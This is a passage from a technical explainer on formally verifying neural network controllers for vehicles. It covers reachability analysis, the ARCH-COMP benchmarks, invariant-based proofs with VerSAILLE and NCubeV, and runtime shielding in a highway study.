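2. It computes a set that contains every position and speed the vehicle can have until the next reading, for every state in the current set and every output within the bounds.
3. It takes the states possible at the end of the period as the new current set.

The set from step 2 is called a flowpipe. It covers every moment of the period, so it includes any collision with a thin wall between two readings. If no flowpipe overlaps an obstacle, the vehicle is safe until the last period ends. When the obstacle moves, the state also includes its position and speed, and the test is whether the gap between the vehicle and the obstacle can fall below the required distance.

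Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, give the short proof that this procedure is sound. Let $\mathcal{R}_k$ be the true set of states after $k$ periods, $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_k$ the computed one, and $\Phi$ the motion over one period. The two sets are equal at the start, and each round guarantees

$$\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_{k+1} \supseteq \Phi(\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_k)$$

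If the computed set $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_k$ contains the true set $\mathcal{R}_k$, then $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_{k+1}$ contains everything reachable from $\mathcal{R}_k$ in one step, which is $\mathcal{R}_{k+1}$. By induction, the computed set contains the true one at every step.

Their method returns either PROVEN or UNKNOWN. Since UNKNOWN does not mean unsafe, tools also look for real violations. The verifier CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the rule, CORA repeats that run with sets, because an ordinary simulation contains small numerical errors and cannot prove a violation by itself.

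### Why the sets grow

Each round starts from the set computed in the previous one, so any slack in that set carries over and grows. The two-neuron planner shows how quickly this happens. This example keeps the arithmetic short by assuming that the car can always advance exactly as far as the network plans. The car starts 20 to 30 metres from the obstacle. The table compares the true gaps with three ways of computing them.

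| Time | True gap | Ranges only | Ranges, start set in ten pieces | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 to 30 m | 20 to 30 m | 20 to 30 m | 20 to 30 m |
| 1 s | 10 to 12.5 m | 0 to 22.5 m | 9 to 13.5 m | 8.75 to 12.5 m |
| 2 s | 10 m | −12.5 to 22.5 m | 7.5 to 12.5 m | 8.75 to 10.8 m |

The true gaps converge on 10 metres, because a car that starts further away plans a longer advance. Plain ranges lose this connection in every round, and after two seconds the computed set includes cars 12.5 metres past the front of the obstacle. By then the computed set has grown from 10 to 35 metres wide, although the true set has shrunk to a point.

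The shape used to store the sets also adds error, which is called the wrapping effect. Suppose a verifier stores every set as a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the vehicle's motion turns the set by 45 degrees in each period without changing its size. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box 1.41 times as wide, and the verifier then turns that larger box in the next period. After eight periods the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as it should be. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), the wrapping effect often made errors compound rapidly when researchers simply joined a network verifier to a tool for vehicle motion.

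The wrapping effect still matters in current tools. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a verifier that outputs its sets as upright boxes. CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, was faster on the tasks in which a vehicle turns, and Akinwande and colleagues think the wrapping effect is probably why.

### Splitting, dependence and better shapes

The simplest remedy is to cut the start set into pieces and follow each piece separately. With ten pieces, plain ranges are enough to prove that the two-neuron planner keeps at least 5 metres away. But at ten pieces per quantity, a robot with four quantities in its state needs 10,000 runs, and a drone with twelve needs a trillion.

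A verifier can also split a set partway through the run, once it has become too large. Akinwande and colleagues compared this with splitting only the start set, using 96 pieces in both cases. On the two tasks they tested, splitting at later steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller and took 15 to 25 per cent more computing time.

Zonotopes, which PyRAT uses for single networks, can also carry connections from one round to the next. A zonotope is a centre $c$ plus a sum of vectors $g_i$, each multiplied by a coefficient that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1:

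$$x = c + \beta_1 g_1 + \beta_2 g_2 + \dots + \beta_q g_q, \qquad -1 \le \beta_i \le 1$$

For the two-neuron planner, the gap at the start is $25 + 5\beta_1$. One second later it is $10.625 + 1.25\beta_1 + 0.625\beta_2$. Both formulas use the same $\beta_1$, so the second still reflects that a car which started further away has the larger gap. $\beta_2$ covers the error from replacing a ReLU with a pair of parallel lines. In the next second much of the $\beta_1$ term cancels, as it does in reality. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) bases its method on keeping such dependencies between the network and the vehicle intact over many steps.

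Every round adds coefficients, so a tool must eventually merge some, which again loses some information. Zonotopes also have flat sides, whereas a turning vehicle produces curved sets. CORA therefore uses polynomial zonotopes, in which coefficients can multiply one another.

Taylor models describe the state as a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. In Wang and colleagues' tool, the polynomial's variables are the start state $x_0$ and the time $t$:

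$$x(t) \in p(x_0, t) + [a, b]$$

The polynomial shows directly how the vehicle's position depends on where it started. Wang and colleagues say that such methods often give more accurate sets, particularly for large start sets and long runs, but that the polynomials take a lot of computation.

A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near the centre of the set and can fail badly towards the edges. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with the function $1/(1+25x^2)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. With a polynomial of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the function's true range, and a higher degree makes it worse. A Chebyshev polynomial, which is fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. The problem affects controllers that switch smoothly between modes, and the sharper the switch, the narrower the sets that a Taylor polynomial can handle.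 Using Chebyshev polynomials instead changed some of their results from UNKNOWN to PROVEN.

### Adaptive cruise control behind a braking car

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for closed-loop verifiers, much as VNN-COMP is for open-loop ones. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks, all on the same computer. The benchmark closest to everyday driving is an adaptive cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. Ten times a second it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego vehicle's speed, the distance to the leader and the difference in speed, and outputs an acceleration command.

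The leader starts 90 to 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the ego vehicle starts 10 to 11 metres along at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The leader then receives a command to brake at 2 m/s². For the next five seconds, or 50 control periods, the gap must be at least the time-gap distance, which is 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds times the ego vehicle's speed.

The initial gap is between 90 − 11 = 79 metres and 110 − 10 = 100 metres. The required distance is 10 + 1.4 × 30 = 52 metres, or 52.3 metres at the upper end of the speed range. The car therefore starts with at least 26 metres to spare. All four tools proved the property:

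| Tool | How it represents sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| immrax | Intervals, with linear bounds for the network | 0.12 s |
| JuliaReach | Taylor models and zonotopes | 0.49 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models, with linear bounds for the network | 2.9 s |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | 3.2 s |

immrax solved a slightly different problem, in which the network updates its command continuously instead of ten times a second. The times also depend on the programming language of each tool, as Sasaki and colleagues point out.

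An ego vehicle could satisfy this property without braking. In five seconds the leader slows from 32 to about 23 m/s and covers roughly 139 metres. An ego vehicle that kept driving at 30.2 m/s would cover 151 metres, leaving a gap of about 67 metres in the worst case. It would first break the distance rule after about 6.6 seconds and hit the leader after about 10. The five-second proof therefore shows that the network does not accelerate into the leader, but not that it brakes in time. A longer horizon or an emergency stop by the leader would test that.

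### A robot that has to go around an obstacle

The navigation benchmark requires a harder motion. A robot starts at rest in a square with both coordinates between 2.9 and 3.1, and must be in a goal square around the origin six seconds later. A square obstacle, with both coordinates between 1 and 2, blocks the direct route. The network receives the robot's position, heading and speed every 0.2 seconds and controls how fast the robot turns and accelerates.

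The benchmark includes two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single states, to make it less sensitive to small differences.

| Tool | Ordinary controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s, with 640 pieces | 22.5 s, with 25 pieces |
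| JuliaReach | No proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result listed | 32.6 s, with 225 pieces and continuous updates |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the robust controller than on the ordinary one, which it could prove safe only by repeatedly splitting sets. CROWN-Reach had to split the start square into 640 pieces, each 5 by 12.5 millimetres if one unit is a metre. When a network's output changes sharply between neighbouring states, the sets spread out, and the verifier has to split them to keep them away from the obstacle. Both controllers are safe, so the difference in time does not mean that one drives better.

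### Aircraft that are safe from some starts

VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend, is an example of how the verification result can depend on the set of starting states. It consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. In the benchmark, an intruder in level flight starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is already descending towards it. The property requires the vertical distance to be more than 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds.

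A pilot can follow an advisory more or less firmly. The tools could not efficiently cover every choice, so the organisers allowed two simplified pilots. One always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, and the other always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases:

| Initial rate of descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
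|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

At 28.5 feet per second, no network could have satisfied the property. Even if the pilot pulled up at the strongest permitted rate, a third of gravity, from the first second, the aircraft would come within 96 feet of the intruder's height. Every state in this start set is in the equivalent of LaValle's region of inevitable collision. At 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft still has enough room to avoid a violation, so the violation comes from the advisories and the pilot's weak response to them.

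The property is also stricter than avoiding a near mid-air collision, which requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally as well. At the end of the ten seconds, they are still 15 seconds away from meeting. However, the proofs may miss some unsafe outcomes. A pilot who chooses the worst acceleration at every step does not necessarily produce the worst outcome, because a different choice might have led to a different advisory later. Settling this would require analyzing all combinations of choices.

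### Spacecraft docking and a drone

No tool has solved the docking benchmark. A spacecraft approaches another from 70 to 106 metres away in each of two directions, drifting at up to 0.28 m/s in each. For 40 seconds its speed must stay below a limit that falls as it gets closer:

$$\text{speed} \le 0.2 + 2n \cdot \text{distance}, \qquad n = 0.001027$$

The spacecraft behaves well in simulations, but CORA's computed sets grow uncontrollably, and after 95 seconds it returns "unknown". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set also leaves very little margin. At its nearest corner, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 m/s, so an error of 0.007 m/s in the sets is enough to prevent a proof. JuliaReach did verify a version with half the initial drift, which raises the smallest starting margin to 0.2 m/s.

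The drone benchmark, whose state has twelve quantities, shows how much the choice of method can matter. The drone starts within 0.4 metres of a reference point in each direction, with some initial velocity, and must climb to a height of about 1 metre and stay there. CORA proved that it does in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the start set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved it only for a start set one hundredth as wide in each of the six quantities that vary, which has a trillionth of the volume.

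### Tools that change the problem

Several of these results concern a modified system, and a modification can change whether the property holds. immrax assumes throughout that the network reacts continuously. On a benchmark where a network must balance a pendulum, the other three tools proved the property for the sampled controller, while immrax found a violation for the continuous one. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had already traced different results on two benchmarks to this change. A car's computer works in fixed cycles, so a proof for continuous updates does not apply to it without further argument.

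Treating time as a series of steps has a similar effect. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the 2025 benchmarks after replacing the continuous motion with

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k)\,\Delta t$$

where $f$ gives the rate of change of the state. This formula assumes that the rate stays constant during each step. In this version CLIPPER proved the cruise control benchmark in 0.5 seconds and CORA took 60. CLIPPER produced usable sets for 10 of the 12 tasks, more than any other tool in the comparison, but the drone and docking tasks defeated all of them.

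Akinwande and colleagues list four tasks as false in the stepped version. Competition tools proved three of them, including the pendulum, for continuous motion and found a violation in the fourth, an aeroplane task. The results for the first three do not conflict, because the stepped and continuous versions are different systems. Xie and Alanwar also work with steps, and explain that a proof about the real motion would additionally need a bound on the error of each step and a set that covers the time between steps.

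### Seconds, small start sets and small networks

Sasaki and colleagues report that no network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The cruise controller has roughly 1,800 parameters, while DrivoR has 40 million. Progress has been slower than in open-loop verification. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) listed proofs for emergency braking and cruise control with networks of 50 to 200 neurons, and the networks of 2026 are only a few times larger. CLIPPER's developers still call scalability the central obstacle.

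These networks also command accelerations, turns or forces directly instead of outputting a trajectory. To analyse a planner like DrivoR in the same way, a verifier would have to model how a tracking controller responds to the eight planned poses and how the car then moves, and repeat this each time the planner replans.

The start sets are small as well. The navigation robot begins in a square with sides of 0.2 units, standing still and facing one exact direction. If the units are metres, covering a 10-by-10-metre yard would take 2,500 such squares for a single heading and speed. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce this kind of work by combining the forward calculation with a backward one.

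The surroundings are fixed in advance. The navigation network does not receive the obstacle's position, so moving the obstacle would require a new controller and a new proof. The leading car follows one braking command, and the intruder never changes course. Tran and Xiang wrote that verifiers could not handle systems with perception components. The emergency-braking studies that replace the camera with an image generator have since partly overcome this limit, but only for one stationary obstacle and very small images.

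Time is the hardest limit to remove, because the sets can grow in every control period. The cart-and-pole benchmark lasts only ten seconds, but its network acts every 0.02 seconds, so it has 500 control periods. CORA was the only tool to verify it, and only after shrinking the start set to 40 per cent of its width in each direction. An hour of driving with the cruise controller would take 36,000 control periods.

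### An early study without a time limit

Sun and colleagues had already avoided a fixed horizon in 2018 by working backwards from the obstacles. They start with the regions of the floor plan where the robot's laser scan changes linearly. Combined with ranges for the rest of the robot's state, such as its speed, these regions form a finite number of cells.

The method first assumes that the robot could get from any cell to any other in one step. A solver then removes each move that the network and the robot's motion rule out. Next, the program marks as unsafe every cell that touches an obstacle or the outer wall. It also marks each cell from which the robot might move into an unsafe one, and repeats this until it finds no more. A robot that starts in one of the remaining cells can never enter an unsafe cell.

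The result is conservative because a whole cell counts as unsafe if any state in it might be unsafe. It assumes linear motion and error-free measurements, in addition to the known map and the scanner's fixed direction.

Dividing the floor plan is fast. With 298 laser beams and 12 obstacle and wall corners, it took 87 seconds and produced 142,487 pieces. Analysing the network in each piece takes more computation. A network of 32 neurons has 4.3 billion combinations of active and inactive neurons, but only 11 could occur in the piece that Sun and colleagues examined. Finding them took under three seconds.

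Deeper networks took far longer to analyze. Analyzing one piece took 53 seconds for a network with 62 neurons in two hidden layers, and three and a half hours for one with 62 neurons in three. At the slower rate, a single computer would need about 57 years to analyze all 142,487 pieces.

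## Guarantees with no time limit

The set of safe cells that Sun and colleagues computed is an example of an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. If a vehicle starts in a state that meets the condition, and every action its controller may take from such a state leads to another that meets it, the vehicle will always meet it. If the condition also excludes collisions, the vehicle is safe however long the trip lasts, and an engineer needs to analyse only one control period.

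### A car that chooses its own speed

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the idea with a deliberately unrealistic car. Its position $p$ on a straight line must stay positive, as if there were a wall at zero. The controller chooses a velocity $v$, which the car adopts instantly, and it chooses again after at most $T$ seconds. It may choose any velocity for which

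$$p + Tv > 0$$

After $t$ seconds the car is at $p + tv$. If it is standing still or moving away from the wall, its position is at least $p$. If it is moving towards the wall, its position is lowest at the end of the period, when it is at least $p + Tv$, which is positive. The car's position therefore stays positive up to the next decision, when the same argument applies again, so $p > 0$ is an invariant.

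Suppose $T$ is half a second and the car is 10 metres from the wall. It may approach at any speed below 20 m/s. If it drives at 15 m/s, it is 2.5 metres away at the next decision and must then stay below 5 m/s. A controller that halved the distance in every period would bring the car within a centimetre of the wall after ten periods, and the car would never touch it.

The controller must also always have a permitted action. Here it does, because a velocity of zero passes the test from every positive position.

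For a car that needs time to brake, $p > 0$ is not an invariant. LaValle's vehicle, 2 metres from a wall at 100 km/h, satisfies it but cannot stop in time. An invariant for such a car has to include its speed and require enough room to stop.

### VerSAILLE

Prebet and colleagues write the car's behaviour in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine decisions made at separate moments with continuous motion. The claim about the simple car is

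$$T>0 \wedge p>0 \;\rightarrow\; [(\text{ctrl};\,\text{plant})^*]\; p>0$$

where

$$\text{ctrl} = v := *;\ ?(p+Tv>0) \qquad\quad \text{plant} = t:=0;\ \{p'=v,\ t'=1\ \&\ t\le T\}$$

In "ctrl", the controller picks any velocity, and the question mark discards choices that fail the test. In "plant", the position changes at the rate $v$ for up to $T$ seconds. The star repeats the two parts any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The theorem prover KeYmaera X can check the proof.

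The proof does not mention a particular controller. It covers every controller that sticks to the permitted actions, a set known as a control envelope. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed in 2024 how to extend such a proof to a neural network. Their method, VerSAILLE, has three steps:

1. An engineer proves a control envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, or takes an existing proof from the literature.
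2. A procedure called ModelPlex derives from the envelope a formula that tests a single action in a given state.
3. A network verifier searches for a state inside the invariant in which the network's action fails this test.

If $v^+$ is the velocity the network outputs, the property for the simple car is

$$p > 0 \;\rightarrow\; p + Tv^+ > 0$$

This is an open-loop property of a kind that network verifiers already handle. If a verifier proves it, the network's outputs always stay within what the envelope permits, so the proof about the envelope applies to the car under the network's control for any length of time. After retraining the network, an engineer has to repeat only the search.

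Suppose a network heads for a point one metre from the wall by setting $v = 2(1-p)$, again with decisions every half second. It passes because $p + Tv$ equals 1 from every position. A faster network with $v = 3(1-p)$ fails at distances of 3 metres or more. At 4 metres, for example, it would move towards the wall at 9 m/s and hit it before the next decision.

The search covers only states in the invariant because a network may behave badly in states the car can never reach. The search also catches the mistake of writing an envelope that permits no action. Such an envelope would be trivially safe in the logic, since no run would pass the test, but every network would fail the search.

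### Conditions with squares in them

The simple car's test is linear in $p$ and $v$. With realistic motion, it isn't. Teuber and colleagues use a car that follows another driving at constant speed. Let $p$ be the gap, $v$ the rate at which it changes (negative when the cars are getting closer), and $B$ the strongest braking. The invariant requires the gap to be positive and at least $v^2/(2B)$. A relative acceleration $a$ is then acceptable if

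$$p + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 > \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}$$

and if the gap doesn't close in the middle of the period. The left side is the gap at the next decision, and the right side is the distance the car will then need to lose its remaining closing speed.

The network outputs $a$, so the condition squares an output and multiplies it by an input. At the time, efficient network verifiers accepted only linear comparisons. They also required these comparisons to be arranged simply, whereas conditions derived from a proof nest "and" and "or" many levels deep. For an aircraft system, Teuber and colleagues obtained conditions with up to 112 different comparisons.

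They therefore built NCubeV, which breaks such a problem into pieces that an ordinary verifier can solve. It encloses each curve between straight segments above and below, so every real violation still shows up as a possible one. It then divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions and sends one linear problem per region to a verifier called nnenum. For one of the aircraft networks, NCubeV needed about 19,000 problems, whereas simply expanding the formula could have produced 39 trillion combinations of comparisons.

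Some of the violations that nnenum finds exist only because of the straight segments. NCubeV removes these by checking the original condition exactly. A ReLU network is linear on any region where no neuron switches between active and inactive, so NCubeV can replace the network with a linear function there and pass the condition to a general-purpose solver. The resulting formula has only as many variables as the network has inputs. This final check makes NCubeV complete as well as sound, meaning that, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a real counterexample. It can also list every region in which the network violates the condition.

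### Results from 2024

One of the cruise control networks had four layers of 64 neurons, and about 3 per cent of its inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which caused crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues retrained it, starting roughly 13 per cent of the training runs inside the regions that NCubeV had listed, and repeated this once. NCubeV then needed about two minutes to prove the new network safe for an unlimited time, except at gaps below 0.08 metres, where an emergency brake would have to take over. If the units are metres and seconds, the car can brake at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the result demonstrates the method but doesn't certify a usable cruise controller.

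The same paper reports tests of four closed-loop verifiers on the original network, with a start set containing 0.009 per cent of the states. Only NNV proved anything, taking nearly 12 minutes to show that the car is safe for 0.1 seconds, or one control period. Six general-purpose solvers were given the whole problem at once, and each either stopped without an answer or ran out of time after 12 hours.

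The aircraft networks are similar to the VerticalCAS networks in ARCH-COMP but larger, with six layers of 45 neurons. The envelope came from an earlier proof by other researchers. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight networks, one for each possible previous advisory except "clear of conflict", against an intruder in level flight. They proved that the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe, taking about 20 minutes for each. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one case, the network tells an aircraft to descend after an earlier advisory to climb, and the two aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

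Each advisory determines which network acts next, so an unsafe network may act after either of the two safe ones. The safety proofs for those two networks also do not cover an intruder that is climbing or descending, and a partial search of that case found counterexamples for both.

In a third study, a Zeppelin had to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. The trained network flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but NCubeV found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to a crash only with particular sequences of gusts, which the simulator's random wind hardly ever produced.

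### The 2025 highway study

Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a motorway problem that the organisers of the ABZ conference had set as a challenge. The organisers supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and trained networks. The proof covers two cars on one straight lane, under these assumptions:

- Neither car reverses or exceeds a common speed limit.
- The other car may change its acceleration at any moment, to any value between its hardest braking and its strongest acceleration.
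- The ego vehicle makes a decision at least every $T$ seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals.
- The ego vehicle's brakes may vary in strength, but it can always brake at a guaranteed minimum rate, which is no higher than the other car's maximum.
- The chosen acceleration takes effect immediately, and the controller receives the true positions and speeds.

Let $g$ be the gap between the cars, $v_e$ and $v_f$ the speeds of the ego vehicle and the car in front, $b_e$ the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking and $b_f$ the front car's hardest braking. The invariant compares stopping positions, as RSS does:

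$$g > \frac{v_e^2}{2b_e} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

The gap itself must not be negative either. Whether the ego vehicle may choose an acceleration $a$ depends on which of three cases applies:

1. **It brakes at $b_e$ or harder.** The gap must satisfy the invariant. Harder braking earns no credit, because the brakes may deliver only $b_e$ from the next decision onwards.
2. **It brakes more gently but stops within $T$ seconds.** The gap must be large enough for a stop at the chosen rate, so $|a|$ replaces $b_e$ in the formula.
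3. **It will still be moving after $T$ seconds.** The gap must cover the distance travelled until then, plus a stop at $b_e$ from the new speed:

$$g > v_eT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v_e+aT)^2}{2b_e} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

The formula in case 3 is the RSS distance, with the acceleration the car has actually chosen in place of the highest one it might choose. With the figures from the earlier RSS example (both cars at 20 m/s, decisions every second, $b_e$ of 4 m/s² and $b_f$ of 8 m/s²), the ego vehicle's options depend on the gap as follows:

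| Chosen action | Case | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² or harder | 1 | 25 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 3 | 34.5 m |
| Hold the speed | 3 | 45 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 3 | 56.5 m |

At a gap of 40 metres, for example, the car has to brake but need not brake hard. At 25 metres or less, it is outside the invariant, so the proof does not cover it.

When the ego vehicle is in front, the danger is a follower that speeds up. Prebet and colleagues handle this case by applying the same argument in a reference frame that moves at the speed limit. In that frame, both cars roll backwards, and a car that reaches the limit has stopped. KeYmaera X checks the two main safety proofs in about 15 seconds each, although people had to write the proof scripts first. The researchers tested networks only with the ego vehicle behind.

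#### A brake that accelerates

In the specification, the network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. When Prebet and colleagues examined the supplied networks by hand, they found that the commands worked differently in the simulator. "Brake" lowered a target speed by 5 m/s and "faster" raised it by 5 m/s, and a simple controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. If the car is driving at 10 m/s and the target is 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. Prebet and colleagues point out that "faster" can similarly slow the car down.

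A "brake" command that can cause acceleration might go unnoticed in an ordinary test, because the network learns to drive with whatever the commands do. But it invalidates the proof, which relies on braking as the action that is always permitted inside the invariant. The researchers therefore switched the simulator to a mode in which the commands set the acceleration directly, and trained new networks.

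#### Two networks that passed their tests

The first new network, which had two layers of 256 neurons, never crashed in 1,000 simulated drives. Prebet and colleagues then used NCubeV to check it for traffic with two cars, which took 3.6 hours and produced 14,917 counterexample regions. In each region, the network holds its speed or accelerates when the gap is too small for that action.

An unsafe decision doesn't always end in a crash, since the car in front may keep going. To find out which ones did, the researchers started simulations from the counterexample regions. They counted 538 crashes when the front car behaved as it normally does in the simulator, and 3,593 when it made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all 538. Every simulation began in a situation the verifier had already identified as dangerous, so these figures are not crash rates.

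Prebet and colleagues trace the failure to the training. The simulator controls the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for studying congestion, and cars that follow it rarely brake hard. The network therefore had little opportunity to learn how to respond when the car ahead brakes hard. It also trained with full braking power, although the specification allows for weaker brakes, and it started from a narrow range of situations.

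They changed all of this for the second network. Four in five training runs started inside the invariant, and in each control round a car had a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency stop. They assumed that both cars brake at exactly 5 m/s², and reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make it easier to verify. Like the first network, it had no crashes in 1,000 drives, but this time it was following a braking car.

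NCubeV checked the second network for traffic with two to five cars. After 1.9 hours it had found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. These counts are higher than the first network's, but the two checks covered different traffic and different brakes, so they don't show that the second network is worse. The crashes show that 1,000 crash-free drives are weak evidence of safety, even when the drives include the dangerous manoeuvre.

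The simulator again caused some of the crashes because it moves the cars in small time steps instead of continuously. As a result, the ego vehicle crashed even when it made an emergency stop in 181 simulations of normal traffic and 40 with a braking front car. This seemed to contradict the proof, but these crashes disappeared with finer time steps. Nearly all the crashes caused by the network's decisions remained.

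#### Monitoring and shielding

The formula from ModelPlex can also check a network's actions while it drives. Prebet and colleagues tried this in two ways with the first network. A monitor lets the network's action through if it passes the check and otherwise brakes. A shield uses the network's ranking of all three actions and chooses the highest-ranked one that passes. Each figure comes from 1,000 drives that started inside the invariant, and the reward is the score the network learned to maximise.

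| | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic: reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Normal traffic: crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Front car makes an emergency stop, ego vehicle has weak brakes: reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Same situation: crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

The network that had driven perfectly in normal traffic crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives behind a braking car. Adding either the monitor or the shield prevented all of these crashes. In normal traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5 per cent, while the shield did not reduce it. The shield held the car's speed constant in 6.3 per cent of time steps, whereas the monitored car never held its speed.

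The study did not prove either network safe on its own, so its only guarantee with no time limit applies to the car with a shield. Even that guarantee holds only for the car in the model. This kind of shield normally checks actions only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. The simulator deviated from the model so often that the shield would have been inactive most of the time, so Prebet and colleagues had to relax this requirement. They also had to widen the speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside them.

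They blame the simulator throughout and conclude that it is not a reliable basis for training safe networks. But they also ask whether they should have written a different model for the original commands. Here the written specification showed which side was wrong. Many projects have no such document, so a mismatch isn't enough to determine this.

### Computing the safe set instead of proving it

An engineer can also have a program compute the invariant, as Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) do for cruise control and lane keeping in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*. They look for a control invariant set, a set of states from each of which some permitted control can keep the vehicle in the set forever. The verifier then only has to check that, from every state in the set, the controller's command keeps the vehicle in the set at the next step.

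Unlike VerSAILLE, this method examines the program code that would run in the car, using a tool that explores the code's possible executions. Such tools cannot handle large networks, so for neural controllers Nenchev and colleagues use two tools. One checks the code that loads and runs the network, with a much smaller network in place of the real one. The other, a network verifier, checks the real network. They applied the method to seven types of controller and report verification times of minutes.

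A preliminary version from 2024 covered only cruise control and modeled the vehicles' motion with linear equations in steps of 0.2 seconds. The invariant sets had flat sides, so an ordinary network verifier could check them. Unlike the proofs of Prebet and colleagues, those in the 2024 version don't cover the continuous motion between steps. Of the four controllers in that study, only one, which plans ahead with an explicit model, passed every check. A network with 30 neurons failed them all. The Intelligent Driver Model, the formula behind highway-env's traffic, passed with the smallest safe set but failed with larger ones, because these include more situations in which a car has to brake early. A proof over a small set therefore doesn't rule out faults just outside it.

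Another way to reduce the work is to check only the states in which the controller's choice matters. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha et al.) studies a simplified encounter in which an intruder actively tries to hit the aircraft. The paper calls a state critical if the aircraft can escape only by acting correctly at once. The other states from which it can escape need no check, because it can still escape at the next step whatever it does now. A network that acts correctly in every critical state never lets the aircraft enter a state from which escape is uncertain, so it avoids all collisions.

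They divided the possible encounters into 23.2 million cubes, of which 185,000, or 0.8 per cent, were critical. The solver proved a small network safe in 21,400 of the critical cubes and found counterexamples in more than 90 per cent of the rest. But only 9.9 per cent of randomly sampled encounters ever entered a critical cube, so tests of the network would mostly have covered states in which its decision made no difference.

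To avoid nonlinear conditions, Genin and colleagues replaced the curved boundaries with constant values on a grid, which is simpler but less exact than NCubeV's straight segments. When Teuber and colleagues rebuilt this approach for their cruise control network, it hadn't finished after 50 hours, while NCubeV had found the network unsafe in 87 seconds.

*Vancomycert* (2026), a study of automated drug delivery, lists barrier certificates alongside VerSAILLE among the methods that go beyond a fixed time horizon. A barrier certificate is a function that defines a boundary between safe and unsafe states that no motion of the system can cross. A neural network can learn this function, which avoids working out the invariant by hand, but a verifier must then prove that the learned function is correct. According to Teuber and colleagues, as of 2024 researchers had managed this for continuous motion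 only with simple linear controllers.

### The price of an unlimited guarantee

The guarantee has no time limit, but it holds only while traffic behaves as it does in the model, which someone has to build. The highway study models a single lane where no car ever cuts in. When there is a third, fourth and fifth car, Prebet and colleagues assume that each is faster than the one behind it, so the gaps between them always grow. In a queue that is closing up, the cars behind are faster. They regard the two-car case as the core of the problem even on roads with several lanes, which is plausible for keeping a distance along the lane. Lane changes, bends and pedestrians would each need a new envelope and a new proof.

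For some vehicles, nobody can yet prove a guarantee with no time limit. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) studies a drone that can stay in the air for an arbitrary time, depending on the wind, so such a guarantee is the natural goal. However, the drone's motion is too complex for KeYmaera X and similar tools. The researchers had to replace the goal with two easier ones, one that leaves out the analysis of the overall motion and another that covers only a limited time.

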